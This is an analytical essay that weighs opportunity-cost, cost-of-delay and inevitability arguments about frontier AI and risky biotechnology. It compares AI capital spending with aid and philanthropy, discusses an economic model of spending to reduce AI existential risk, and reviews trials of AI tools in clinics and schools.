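# Opportunity costs and inevitability arguments for frontier AI and risky biotechnology

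## The two arguments and the technologies they concern

People who disagree about whether to develop a dangerous technology often use two kinds of argument. An opportunity-cost argument compares the technology with what else the same money, talent or time could achieve. An inevitability argument starts from the belief that the technology will arrive whatever any one person, company or government decides. Both are common in disputes over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. People also use them in disputes over experiments that make microbes more dangerous and over the possible creation of "mirror life", organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life.

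Opportunity cost can be an argument for or against a technology. Critics say the resources it uses could be better spent elsewhere, while supporters say people die waiting for its benefits. Inevitability is a third argument, and the strength of each argument depends partly on the other two.

### Costs, alternatives and margins

The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. If a woman keeps old furniture in a spare room that a lodger would rent for $500 a month, storing the furniture costs her $500 a month, even though she pays nobody for the storage. If a music teacher would also pay $300 to give lessons there, the cost is still $500, not $800, because she could let the room to only one of them. Likewise, if a billion dollars could either buy vaccines or build schools, spending it on something else gives up only the better of the two.

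A counterfactual is what would have happened if someone had not made a given choice, and it can differ from the best alternative. Suppose the woman dislikes having strangers in the house and would leave the room empty if she sold the furniture. The opportunity cost is still $500 a month, because she could rent out the room, but selling the furniture would not bring in any of that money. The difference between what a resource could do elsewhere and what it would do matters whenever someone proposes to stop one activity for the sake of another.

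Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units, while marginal cost is the cost of the next unit. A clinic that spends $90,000 a year on rent and salaries, plus $1 on each of 10,000 doses of vaccine, has an average cost of $10 a dose. One more dose costs it $1 as long as the nurses have time to spare. Once everybody in town has had the vaccine and the next patient lives a day's drive away, one more dose may cost $80. Anyone deciding where to spend new money needs the marginal cost, which can be much higher or lower than the average.

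### What the technologies are

Developers train a frontier AI model by feeding huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips in data centres, where an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output improves. The run that produces a released model is the last step of a longer search by the company's researchers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that such final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the share at 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for things like experiments, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) and models that the companies never released. Using press reports of Anthropic's finances, Epoch AI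 estimates that the company devoted about 42% of its 2025 expenses to computing for research and development, 28% to computing for customers, and 30% to staff and everything else. Only part of "AI spending" therefore pays for capability progress, meaning growth in what the technology can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts announced data-centre investments at hundreds of billions of dollars, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* counted only five labs at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025.

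Gain-of-function research consists of experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is uncontroversial, and the dispute concerns experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or more virulent. Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021), in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, trace the term's use in policy to two projects on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than 60% of the people it was known to have infected, but it seldom passed from one person to another. Two teams, under Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, each produced versions that spread between ferrets in neighbouring cages, to learn which genetic changes health authorities should look for in wild viruses. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, set out four criteria for a potential pandemic pathogen: it spreads efficiently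 among people, or probably would; it causes serious disease; people have no existing immunity that would limit it; and it differs genetically from the pathogens now in circulation. These criteria probably cover samples of smallpox as well as new laboratory strains, since smallpox no longer circulates.

There is disagreement about which research should count as worrying. Warmbrod and colleagues point out that a definition covering every manipulation of a microbe would include the routine work of diagnostic laboratories. A definition limited to deliberate genetic engineering would miss Kawaoka's experiments, which relied on random mutations. Warmbrod and colleagues would instead look for gains in host range, transmissibility, ability to cause disease, and ability to escape vaccines and drugs. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced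 rules from 2017 and 2024 in July 2026, lists seven outcomes, including all four of those gains and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of the seven, if the result could have serious consequences for society. A footnote extends the ban to the creation of mirror organisms.

No mirror organism exists yet. Many biological molecules are chiral, which means that they come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror organism would do the reverse. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain that existing life cannot evolve into mirror life, because evolution moves in small steps and would have to invert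 every such molecule at once. Chemists can already make large mirror-image proteins and stretches of mirror-image genetic material, and other groups are trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Combining these skills could produce a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues thought this was at least a decade away. Kalra, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate ten to 30 years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND. Participants in a 2026 workshop of the U.S. National Academies saw few risks in single mirror molecules, which are attractive as drugs because they resist normal biological breakdown. The alarm is about whole mirror cells that could reproduce, since immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop them.

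### The three arguments, premise by premise

Argument A, from better uses:

1. The money, people and equipment that go into the technology could go to something else.
2. They would do more good there.
3. If their owners withdrew them from the technology, they would in fact go there.
4. Whoever controls resources ought to put them where they do the most good.

So the resources should move.

The Climate and Community Institute, an American think tank, makes this type of argument about AI in *AI First* (2026). It wants the state to redirect the capacity that now supports the data-centre boom to clean energy, schools, libraries, social housing and public transport. It concedes that mobilising enough capital for these ends is "tremendously difficult", which is directly relevant to premise 3.

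In biology, the alternative use of resources is usually other research. Lipsitch and Galvani ask what unique public health benefits the pathogen experiments offer compared with spending the same resources on other lines of work. Selgelid (2016) notes in *Gain-of-Function Research* that Lipsitch and co-authors want this comparison made at the margin. They count only the benefits an experiment adds to those of a safer approach, and these must outweigh the added risk.

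Argument B, from the cost of delay:

1. Once it exists, the technology will save or greatly improve many lives.
2. The later it arrives, the more people will die or suffer whom it could have helped.
3. Going faster does not add so much risk that it cancels this gain.
4. A death from waiting counts as much as a death from the technology.

So development should go fast.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this argument about AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient, but without one the patient runs a small risk of dying every day, and that risk accumulates. About 170,000 people die each day without superintelligence, and Bostrom thinks that developing it successfully could prevent a great many of these deaths. Warmbrod and colleagues make a similar but more modest point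 about pathogens. They write that leaving gain-of-function experiments undone also carries a risk, because scientists may then lack knowledge they need to make vaccines quickly.

Argument C, from inevitability:

1. If one developer or country abstains, others will build the same technology.
2. They will build it about as soon, and the result will be about as dangerous.
3. Abstaining is worthwhile only if it changes the outcome.

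So abstaining achieves nothing, and nobody has a reason to do it.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state outright that AI able to replace human workers will come because it is so useful. They write for Mechanize, a company that works towards the full automation of jobs. In their view, developers can only hasten this AI or "wait for others to initiate it in our absence". They accept that people may manage to delay or regulate such a technology, but hold that people can never forgo it altogether.

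### How the arguments bear on one another

A and B both rest on opportunity cost but reach opposite conclusions, so neither side can reject the concept without giving up its own argument. Advocates of A count the benefits lost when resources go to the technology instead of other uses, while advocates of B count the benefits people miss until the technology is available. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), for example, is subtitled "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development". The two sides disagree about which of these losses is larger, and a full account would have to include both.

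What follows from A depends heavily on whether C is true. Suppose an investor takes $100 million out of an AI company and spends it on mosquito nets. If other investors put in the same amount, the company builds what it would have built anyway, on the same schedule. Families in malarial regions still get their nets, but the danger from AI doesn't change. (The gain from the nets must also be adjusted for whatever else the new investors would have done with their money.) If nobody replaces the money, the company's models arrive later or are weaker, which postpones or reduces both their risks and their benefits. Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if a given person or group abstained, can fall anywhere between these extremes. At 60% replacement, the company is $40 million short, and the investor's withdrawal affects the danger somewhat, though less than the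 full $100 million would suggest.

C also weakens B. If a technology will arrive on a certain date whatever anyone does, no lives depend on speed, and campaigning to hasten it is as pointless as campaigning to stop it. Barnett and colleagues avoid this conflict by treating the arrival as fixed but the date as open, and they want the date brought forward for the sake of medical cures and material abundance. This weaker version of C is an argument against a permanent ban, but not against taking five more years for safety work. Someone who wants only that delay has to answer B instead.

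If C is false, the people who could stop the technology are choosing its benefits and its risks together. They cannot justify going ahead by saying that someone else would have taken the risk anyway, and if they abstain, they are responsible for the cures that are lost. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) assumes that C is false for mirror life, since its goal is a world in which every actor able to create mirror life chooses not to.

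### Which premises evidence can test

Each argument combines factual claims with claims about what matters, and evidence can show only the factual claims to be right or wrong.

| Argument | Evidence can bear on | Moral judgement has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A: better uses | Whether the resources can move, what they would achieve elsewhere, and where withdrawn money really goes | Whether owners must do the most good they can, and how to weigh unlike goods such as a library and a medical discovery |
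| B: cost of delay | Whether and when the technology would save lives, and how much risk speed adds | Whether deaths from waiting weigh the same as deaths from the technology, and whose lives count |
| C: inevitability | Whether others would go ahead, how soon, and how dangerously | Whether it can be wrong to take part in something that will happen anyway |

Economists can measure what a vaccination programme costs, and historians can check whether countries gave up a weapon. But superintelligence and mirror bacteria have no track record, so the premises about their risks and benefits rest on forecasts and on reasoning from related cases.

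The advice also depends on moral premises, and changing one can reverse it. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom reasoned mainly from the impersonal view, which counts the value of possible future lives as well as existing ones, and concluded that safety should come far ahead of speed. In a 2026 paper, he adopts the person-affecting view, on which what matters is how outcomes affect people who exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting to get the technology sooner.

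## What the money spent on AI could do instead

Argument A is that the resources behind a technology would do more good elsewhere. AI is a good test of this argument because its largest investors are public companies that report their expected spending to shareholders every quarter. The world spends very little on its poorest people by comparison. But whether redirecting the money would do more good depends on what an extra dollar of aid would achieve and where money withdrawn from AI would go.

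### The sums

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived things such as buildings and machines. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the forecasts of the four largest spenders for 2026:

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
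| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same October figures for Amazon and Microsoft. The four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely for 2027. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the 2025 capital expenditure of the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion.

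These totals overstate what the four companies spend on AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only about two thirds of its capital spending in the third quarter. Many of the new computers will serve customers instead of training stronger models. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing bills would count some machines twice, because both rent from companies in the table.

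In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates total American investment in data centres and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, whose projection appears in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, expects the buildout to cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would be larger, relative to the economy, than the railway, highway and telecommunications booms.

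Rich countries that report to the OECD gave a little over $210 billion in official development aid in 2024, before deep cuts in 2025. Aid for health came to about $40 billion in 2025, according to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. The four companies' capex is about three and a half times all official aid and 18 times aid for health. The estimated cost of ending extreme poverty depends heavily on how well a programme can find the poor. About 800 million people live below the World Bank's line of $3 a day, and sending each of them one dollar a day would cost roughly $290 billion a year, before delivery costs.

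### Twenty million lives

GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities with the largest effect per dollar, estimates that saving a life through its best programmes costs roughly $5,000. Most of these programmes protect young children in poor countries from malaria and other diseases. At that price, $100 billion a year, about a seventh of the four companies' capital spending, would save 20 million lives a year.

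The United Nations estimates that just under five million children under five die worldwide each year, from all causes. If $5,000 could prevent any of these deaths, about $25 billion would prevent all of them, and the other $75 billion of a $100 billion budget could not save any more young children that year. Many of these children die of causes that bed nets and pills do not prevent, such as premature birth, and they would need a hospital with trained staff.

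The error is to multiply the marginal cost of saving a life as if it were the average cost. Suppose a season of malaria medicine costs $10 per child everywhere. In districts where it saves one child in 500, a charity spends $5,000 to save a life. Once the charity has covered those districts, it moves on to places where the medicine saves one child in 2,000, and saving a life costs $20,000. Where it saves one in 20,000, saving a life costs $200,000. The cost rises because more of the medicine goes to children who would have lived anyway.

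The following steps are invented, but they show how much this can change the total:

| Part of the $100 billion | Cost per life | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | $5,000 | 200,000 |
| Next $9 billion | $20,000 | 450,000 |
| Last $90 billion | $100,000 | 900,000 |
| All $100 billion | about $64,500 on average | 1,550,000 |

The estimate of lives saved has fallen from 20 million to about 1.5 million. Saving 1.5 million people a year would still be one of the best uses anyone has made of $100 billion, so premise 2 of argument A, that the money would do more good elsewhere, remains plausible. But the multiplication fails, and so does any claim that a calculable number of children die for each data centre built.

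Costs need not rise as steadily as in the table, because some good uses of money are possible only with large sums. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, has collected proposals of this kind in *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026). One is to develop and distribute new vaccines for diseases of the world's poorest people, and another is to fund partnerships with national health systems instead of single treatments. Cash transfers can also use a lot of money. The charity GiveDirectly sends money directly to poor households, and there are hundreds of millions of them.

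Even giving people cash takes preparation. Pollard (2026) explains in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that GiveDirectly's recipients need mobile phones to receive transfers. The charity offers phones for about $15, usually deducted from the first payment, and this year it raised investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more of them. Charities that run clinics or schools also have to hire and train people, and a contributor to the Center's series gives the difficulty of expanding such services as a reason not to give everything to the obvious charities. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, calls this the absorption problem.

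How hard it would be to put the new money to use depends on what one compares it with. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation from July 2026, the magazine's introduction equates the expected new giving with 100 GiveWells, and no organisation grows a hundredfold in a few years. But Alexander Berger, who heads the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, points out there that $40 billion a year is also roughly what the United States cut from its foreign aid in 2025. The programmes that lost that money could probably absorb much of it again if they still have their staff and supply lines. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that 1.8 million American nonprofits already use about $600 billion of donations each year. This is good evidence that American charities such as food banks can use large sums, but much weaker evidence that rural clinics in a country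 like Chad could.

### Where the money would go instead

Premise 3 of argument A is that money withdrawn from the technology would go to the better use. For private capital this is usually false. A company that cancels a data centre has other projects to fund, debts to repay and shareholders to pay. If shareholders get the money, they will mostly buy other shares, bonds or property, because they invested for a return and still want one.

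Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who took part in the *Asterisk* conversation, says that even wealthy people tend to give away only 1% or 1.5% a year. If a company cancelled a $1 billion data centre and gave the money to shareholders who donate at the higher rate, charities would receive $15 million in the first year. If all of that went to programmes that save a life for $5,000, it would save 3,000 people, whereas the full billion would save 200,000. Anyone who proposes to stop the data centre for the sake of the poor has to use the figure of 3,000, which is already a generous guess at what cancelling it would achieve, rather than the opportunity cost of 200,000 lives.

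Some of the money for the buildout has come from cash that shareholders might otherwise have received. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying for its operations and investments. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies together had $62 billion of it over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. There is no sign that the difference would otherwise have gone to charity.

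Data centres probably displace factories and office blocks more often than malaria nets. In a talk, the economist Lael Brainard argued that AI's demand for capital raises the cost of borrowing and crowds out investment in other sectors (Brainard 2025). Furman's data fit that account. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, a gap of about $235 billion a year at the economy's present size. Over the past year, construction spending fell by 22% on factories and by 13% each on offices and warehouses. AI may not have caused all of this, since factories and offices have other problems too.

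The newspaper debate is mostly about whether ordinary Americans benefit from the money spent on AI. Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, calls AI a technology with "hardly any of the benefits trickling down to regular Americans", and complains that companies have never spent so much "to create so few jobs". Smith (2026), also an economist, quotes these lines in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* and answers, "I think that this is basically wrong." He argues that construction employment has grown since late 2022, most of all in the trades that data centres need, and that construction workers' real wages have risen. He adds that Krugman ignores the gains to public budgets, the wider economy and consumers.

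Krugman pointed out that total business construction has barely grown despite the boom. Furman's figures suggest why: spending on construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% over the past year while data centres went up. Both men can therefore be right about the facts they cite: electricians have plenty of work, and much of it would otherwise have been on other sites. Neither proposes giving the money to the world's poor, and Smith's reply leaves open whether it would do more good there.

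### Electricity, chips and engineers

For society as a whole, the real opportunity cost of AI is the resources it uses. Building a data centre takes electricity, chips, concrete and engineers' working hours that nobody else can use at the same time. Buying shares from another investor only transfers money, without using up such resources.

Competition for some of these inputs already shows in their prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that prices have climbed in the sectors that directly supply data centres, including memory chips. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the higher costs are reaching the prices of consumer electronics. People who pay more for a phone because data centres have bought the memory bear a small part of AI's opportunity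 cost. This would include recipients of GiveDirectly's cash if the price of a $15 phone rose for that reason.

Few of these resources could help poor people directly. AI chips can't treat malaria, and electricity generated in Virginia can't be sent to Malawi. Engineers are more flexible, but a chip designer would need years to become useful in public health. Over a decade or two, more resources can move to other uses, because students choose other careers and manufacturers build other factories. A sudden halt to AI spending would therefore leave many of its resources idle or in less productive uses at first, while a gradual shift would waste less.

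Furman estimates how the AI buildout has affected the American economy so far. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. He enters this extra spending into the model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. In the simulation, GDP is about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom, or roughly $100 billion a year, and unemployment is about 0.1 percentage points lower. If he also includes the rise in share prices that came with the boom, which leads shareholders to spend more, GDP is 0.6% higher and unemployment is 0.3 points lower.

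The first number is small mainly because of imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys a $30,000 server from abroad, statisticians add $30,000 of investment and subtract $30,000 of imports, which leaves GDP unchanged. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra investment comes from abroad, and about 90% for computers. Higher interest rates offset some of the remaining gain. The economy was already at what the Federal Reserve regards as full employment, so the model's central bank raises rates to contain inflation, which reduces house-building and other activities that depend on loans.

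This result is weak evidence for argument A, because the simulation covers only the effect of the spending and leaves out anything the finished data centres might add to productivity. Furman calls the present signs of such gains "debatable and not large", and Carollo and colleagues also judge them small so far. A low contribution to GDP also does not show that money was misspent, since $100 billion spent on bed nets for Africa would add almost nothing to American GDP. The point about full employment supports argument A better, because most of the people building a data centre in 2026 would otherwise have been building something else. In a slump, those workers may otherwise have no work, so society gives up little by building the data centre.

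### What governments can move

When a parliament votes to spend less on one thing and more on another, premise 3 holds by law. Shareholders won't redirect money this way, so Argument A is much stronger against public support for AI than against private investment in it.

Public support for AI includes grants, research budgets and tax breaks. Many American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, and a state that ended its exemption could spend the revenue on clinics. It would raise less than the exemption appears to cost, because some companies would avoid the tax by building in a neighbouring state. If all the states ended their exemptions together, companies would have to pay the tax, build abroad or build less.

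A government can also tax private capital and spend the proceeds, which is how most large-scale redirection has to work. The Climate and Community Institute's plan to turn data-centre capacity to public needs relies on this sort of power. Taxing and spending avoids the weakness of appeals to investors, but it needs a majority that wants to spend the money that way.

The American aid cuts of 2025 give reason to doubt that such a majority would choose the world's poor. The US government cut $40 billion a year because it preferred to spend less on aid, while private companies were finding hundreds of billions for chips. Lack of money rarely stops a rich country from giving more, and there is little reason to think the aid would have survived if AI investment had been $40 billion lower that year.

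### Giving from AI fortunes

Supporters of the AI companies have a different reply to argument A. They can say that nobody needs to take money out of AI, because AI is about to make some unusually generous people very rich. The Center for Global Development thinks the boom could lead to $50–100 billion a year in philanthropic spending over the next few years. A widely read essay by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, gives a range of $37–100 billion.

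Three pledges or holdings lie behind most of that:

- Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Pollard values the promise at $112 billion, at the price of the company's stock market debut in November 2026.
- Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. At the debut's valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is $75 billion. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, mentions $100 billion, which assumes a value of $2 trillion.
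- A nonprofit foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson puts at about $130 billion.

Anthropic's staff may add a good deal in donations. Olson reports that the company once matched its early employees' donations three to one, and that about half of all employees take part in donation matching.

Berger estimates total philanthropic assets at perhaps $400 billion and thinks that spending 10% of them a year, or $40 billion, is "not a crazy assumption". American private foundations must pay out only 5% a year, which would come to $20 billion. At the 1.5% that Reich describes as normal among the wealthy, it would be $6 billion. The prediction depends at least as much on how quickly donors give as on how much they have.

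The value of the assets is uncertain. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' promise at the latest private price a month before the debut, and the later figure is about 40% higher. The shares could fall just as fast. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with recipients and timing still open. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects this generation to act with more urgency than earlier ones, but tells Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Hughes-Smith draws a similar lesson from the Giving Pledge, an earlier public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth.

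Reich worries most about donor-advised funds. Donors get the full tax benefit as soon as they put money into a fund, and they decide later which charities should receive the money. The law sets no deadline for giving it away, and the firms that manage the funds earn fees for as long as it stays. Berger is less alarmed, since these funds seem to pay out around 20% a year on average, far more than foundations. Reich answers that many accounts could still pay out nothing for decades. He thinks donors who believe in rapid AI progress have a special reason to give soon, because if AI makes the world rich within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes may need their money afterwards.

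It is also unclear how much of the money will reach the people argument A is concerned with. Anthropic names AI's effects on workers as one possible use of its fund, and has ruled out lobbying and political giving. Other likely causes are AI safety and animal welfare, and at least one founder plans to support a savings programme for American children. Asked about the fund in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy warned against the "arrogance" of technology barons who mistook business success for wisdom about charity. He also found the plans too abstract to judge.

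If the optimists are right and donations reach $40 billion a year, they would equal all present aid for health. Even a quarter of that money, well spent, could save hundreds of thousands of people a year. This would answer the claim that AI money does nothing for the poor, even without counting any benefits from the technology itself. But $40 billion is about 5% of what the four largest companies are investing, and taxpayers would fund part of it. Donors who give away shares that have risen in value avoid tax on the gain, and Berger says the total subsidy for someone in the top tax bracket can approach two to one.

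Philanthropy has a further limit as a defence of building frontier AI. The donations depend on the companies succeeding, so anyone who values the donations has a reason to want the companies to grow. Any danger from the technology grows with the companies, and a vaccination campaign in Nigeria doesn't make an AI model safer. Anyone using this defence would have to show that the donations do enough good to outweigh the added risk, not just that the donations are large.

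### Paying to reduce the danger

Under one version of argument A, the money would stay within AI, but more of it would go to safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) assumes that advanced AI will come and calculates how much a rich country should spend to lower the chance that it kills everyone. Jones also assumes that people are entirely selfish and gives no weight to future generations.

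Jones starts with the value of a statistical life, which American government agencies set at $10 million or more when they judge safety rules. This value is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones applies the same reasoning to AI. To avoid a 1% chance of death, an average American should be willing to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, which is more than a year of GDP per person. If the danger is ten to 20 years away and spending would remove the whole risk, that could justify spending 5–10% of income each year.

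It won't, so Jones needs a term for how well the spending works. His short formula multiplies three things:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of income that should go to reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones puts it at 0.01 or more. He assumes the risk is 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 1.8%, so the United States should spend at least that share of its GDP, or some $600 billion a year.

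In a fuller model, Jones assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP, which is more than $5 trillion a year, or about seven times the capex of the four companies. If the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the optimal share falls to 8.3%. Jones also runs the model with many random combinations of assumptions, and the average optimal share is above 8%. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

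The least certain input to Jones's model is how effective the spending would be. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, and the results are sensitive to the guess. With Jones's other baseline values, optimal spending in his model is zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk. Safety research, like malaria programmes, also has a limited capacity to absorb money. A few thousand specialists cannot usefully spend $600 billion next year, though governments could buy some safety in other ways, such as paying companies to proceed more slowly. Jones makes a good case that a country facing a 1% risk should be willing to pay a great deal, but it may not be able to buy that much safety.

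The $10 million figure measures what people would pay to avoid a risk, while GiveWell's $5,000 is what a charity has to spend to save someone. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that economists value an American as much as 2,000 African children. A man caught in a snowstorm might pay $2,000 for a coat that costs $50 in a shop, but that wouldn't make the shop's coats worth less than his. Parents in Malawi would also give everything they have to save a child. The charity can save a life for so little because cheap medicine still doesn't reach many families.

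Comparing AI safety with bed nets requires a cost per life for both. Suppose $100 billion of safety work lowered the chance of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives on average, at $12,500 each. If it lowered the chance by only 0.01 points, each life would cost $125,000. The same sum would have to lower the chance by 0.25 points to match the 20 million lives in the naive calculation, or by about 0.02 points to match the 1.5 million in the invented table.

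## What frontier AI returns to people in need

Argument A fails if AI relieves more suffering than other uses of its resources would. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without AI.

### Trials in clinics

The clearest success comes from Sweden, a rich country. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women who had breast scans in 2021 and 2022. For half, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard. For the other half, AI software decided whether a scan needed one reader or two, and helped the readers spot signs of cancer. Screening with the software found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Slightly fewer women in the AI group learned of a cancer between screenings (1.55 per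 1,000, against 1.76), though this difference could be due to chance. An earlier analysis, described in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), found that the software cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose model in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes and warn them of possible mistakes. They then followed 9,691 patients for two weeks to see whose treatment failed.

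Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the trial did not show that the tool made patients healthier. The tool did improve the officers' notes and written treatment plans, according to experts who reviewed 2,000 of them.

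The model cost four cents per patient. If it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, each one costs $8 to prevent, not counting computers, software development and staff. At that price even a small benefit would be worth having, but detecting an effect on deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with alerting her to a heart defect in a child who she says would otherwise have gone home, but individual cases like this can't show whether the tool reduces deaths or hospital stays overall.

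A smaller study in Nigeria is a reason for caution about the better notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covered 660 patients at two clinics in Kano. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after reading an AI model's comments. A physician then examined and treated the patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the comments. Academic doctors who saw only the paperwork preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

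The health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The Kenyan experts also judged written records, so they may have rewarded plans that read well without helping the patient more.

### Trials in schools

Results from schools are more encouraging. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. In half of the classrooms, pupils spent two of their four weekly lessons working in pairs with Google's Gemini, which mostly responded with guiding questions instead of answers. After eight weeks of lessons, these pupils scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than those in the other classrooms. A gain of this size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

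Google equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress in poorer countries, a figure that is high partly because pupils there learn little in a normal year. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The AI classrooms also had tablets or computers, and each school had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. Since the other classrooms had ordinary lessons, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from the devices or the novelty.

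A trial in Tennessee suggests that the AI's share of a programme's benefit can be small. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 schools over two years. Some practised mathematics on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what other research predicts for the same website without the tutor. The typical pupil messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The programme cost $15 per pupil a year, so it may still be good value, but mainly as practice software.

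*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that AI tutors can improve learning, depending on how teachers structure the work and how much pupils engage with it. It finds very little evidence on whether the gains last.

### What holds poor countries back

Better advice helps only where people can act on it. *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (Rethink Priorities, 2026) compares AI's abilities with three explanations of why countries stay poor: geography, institutions and trade.

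AI looks most useful against geographic problems such as tropical disease, heat and poor soil, because they are partly due to missing knowledge. It could help researchers find drugs, breed hardier crops and forecast the weather. Rethink Priorities cites text-message weather services that raised harvests by up to 66% in sub-Saharan Africa. But a farmer needs a phone to get the forecast, and a patient with a correct diagnosis still needs a clinic that has the medicine in stock.

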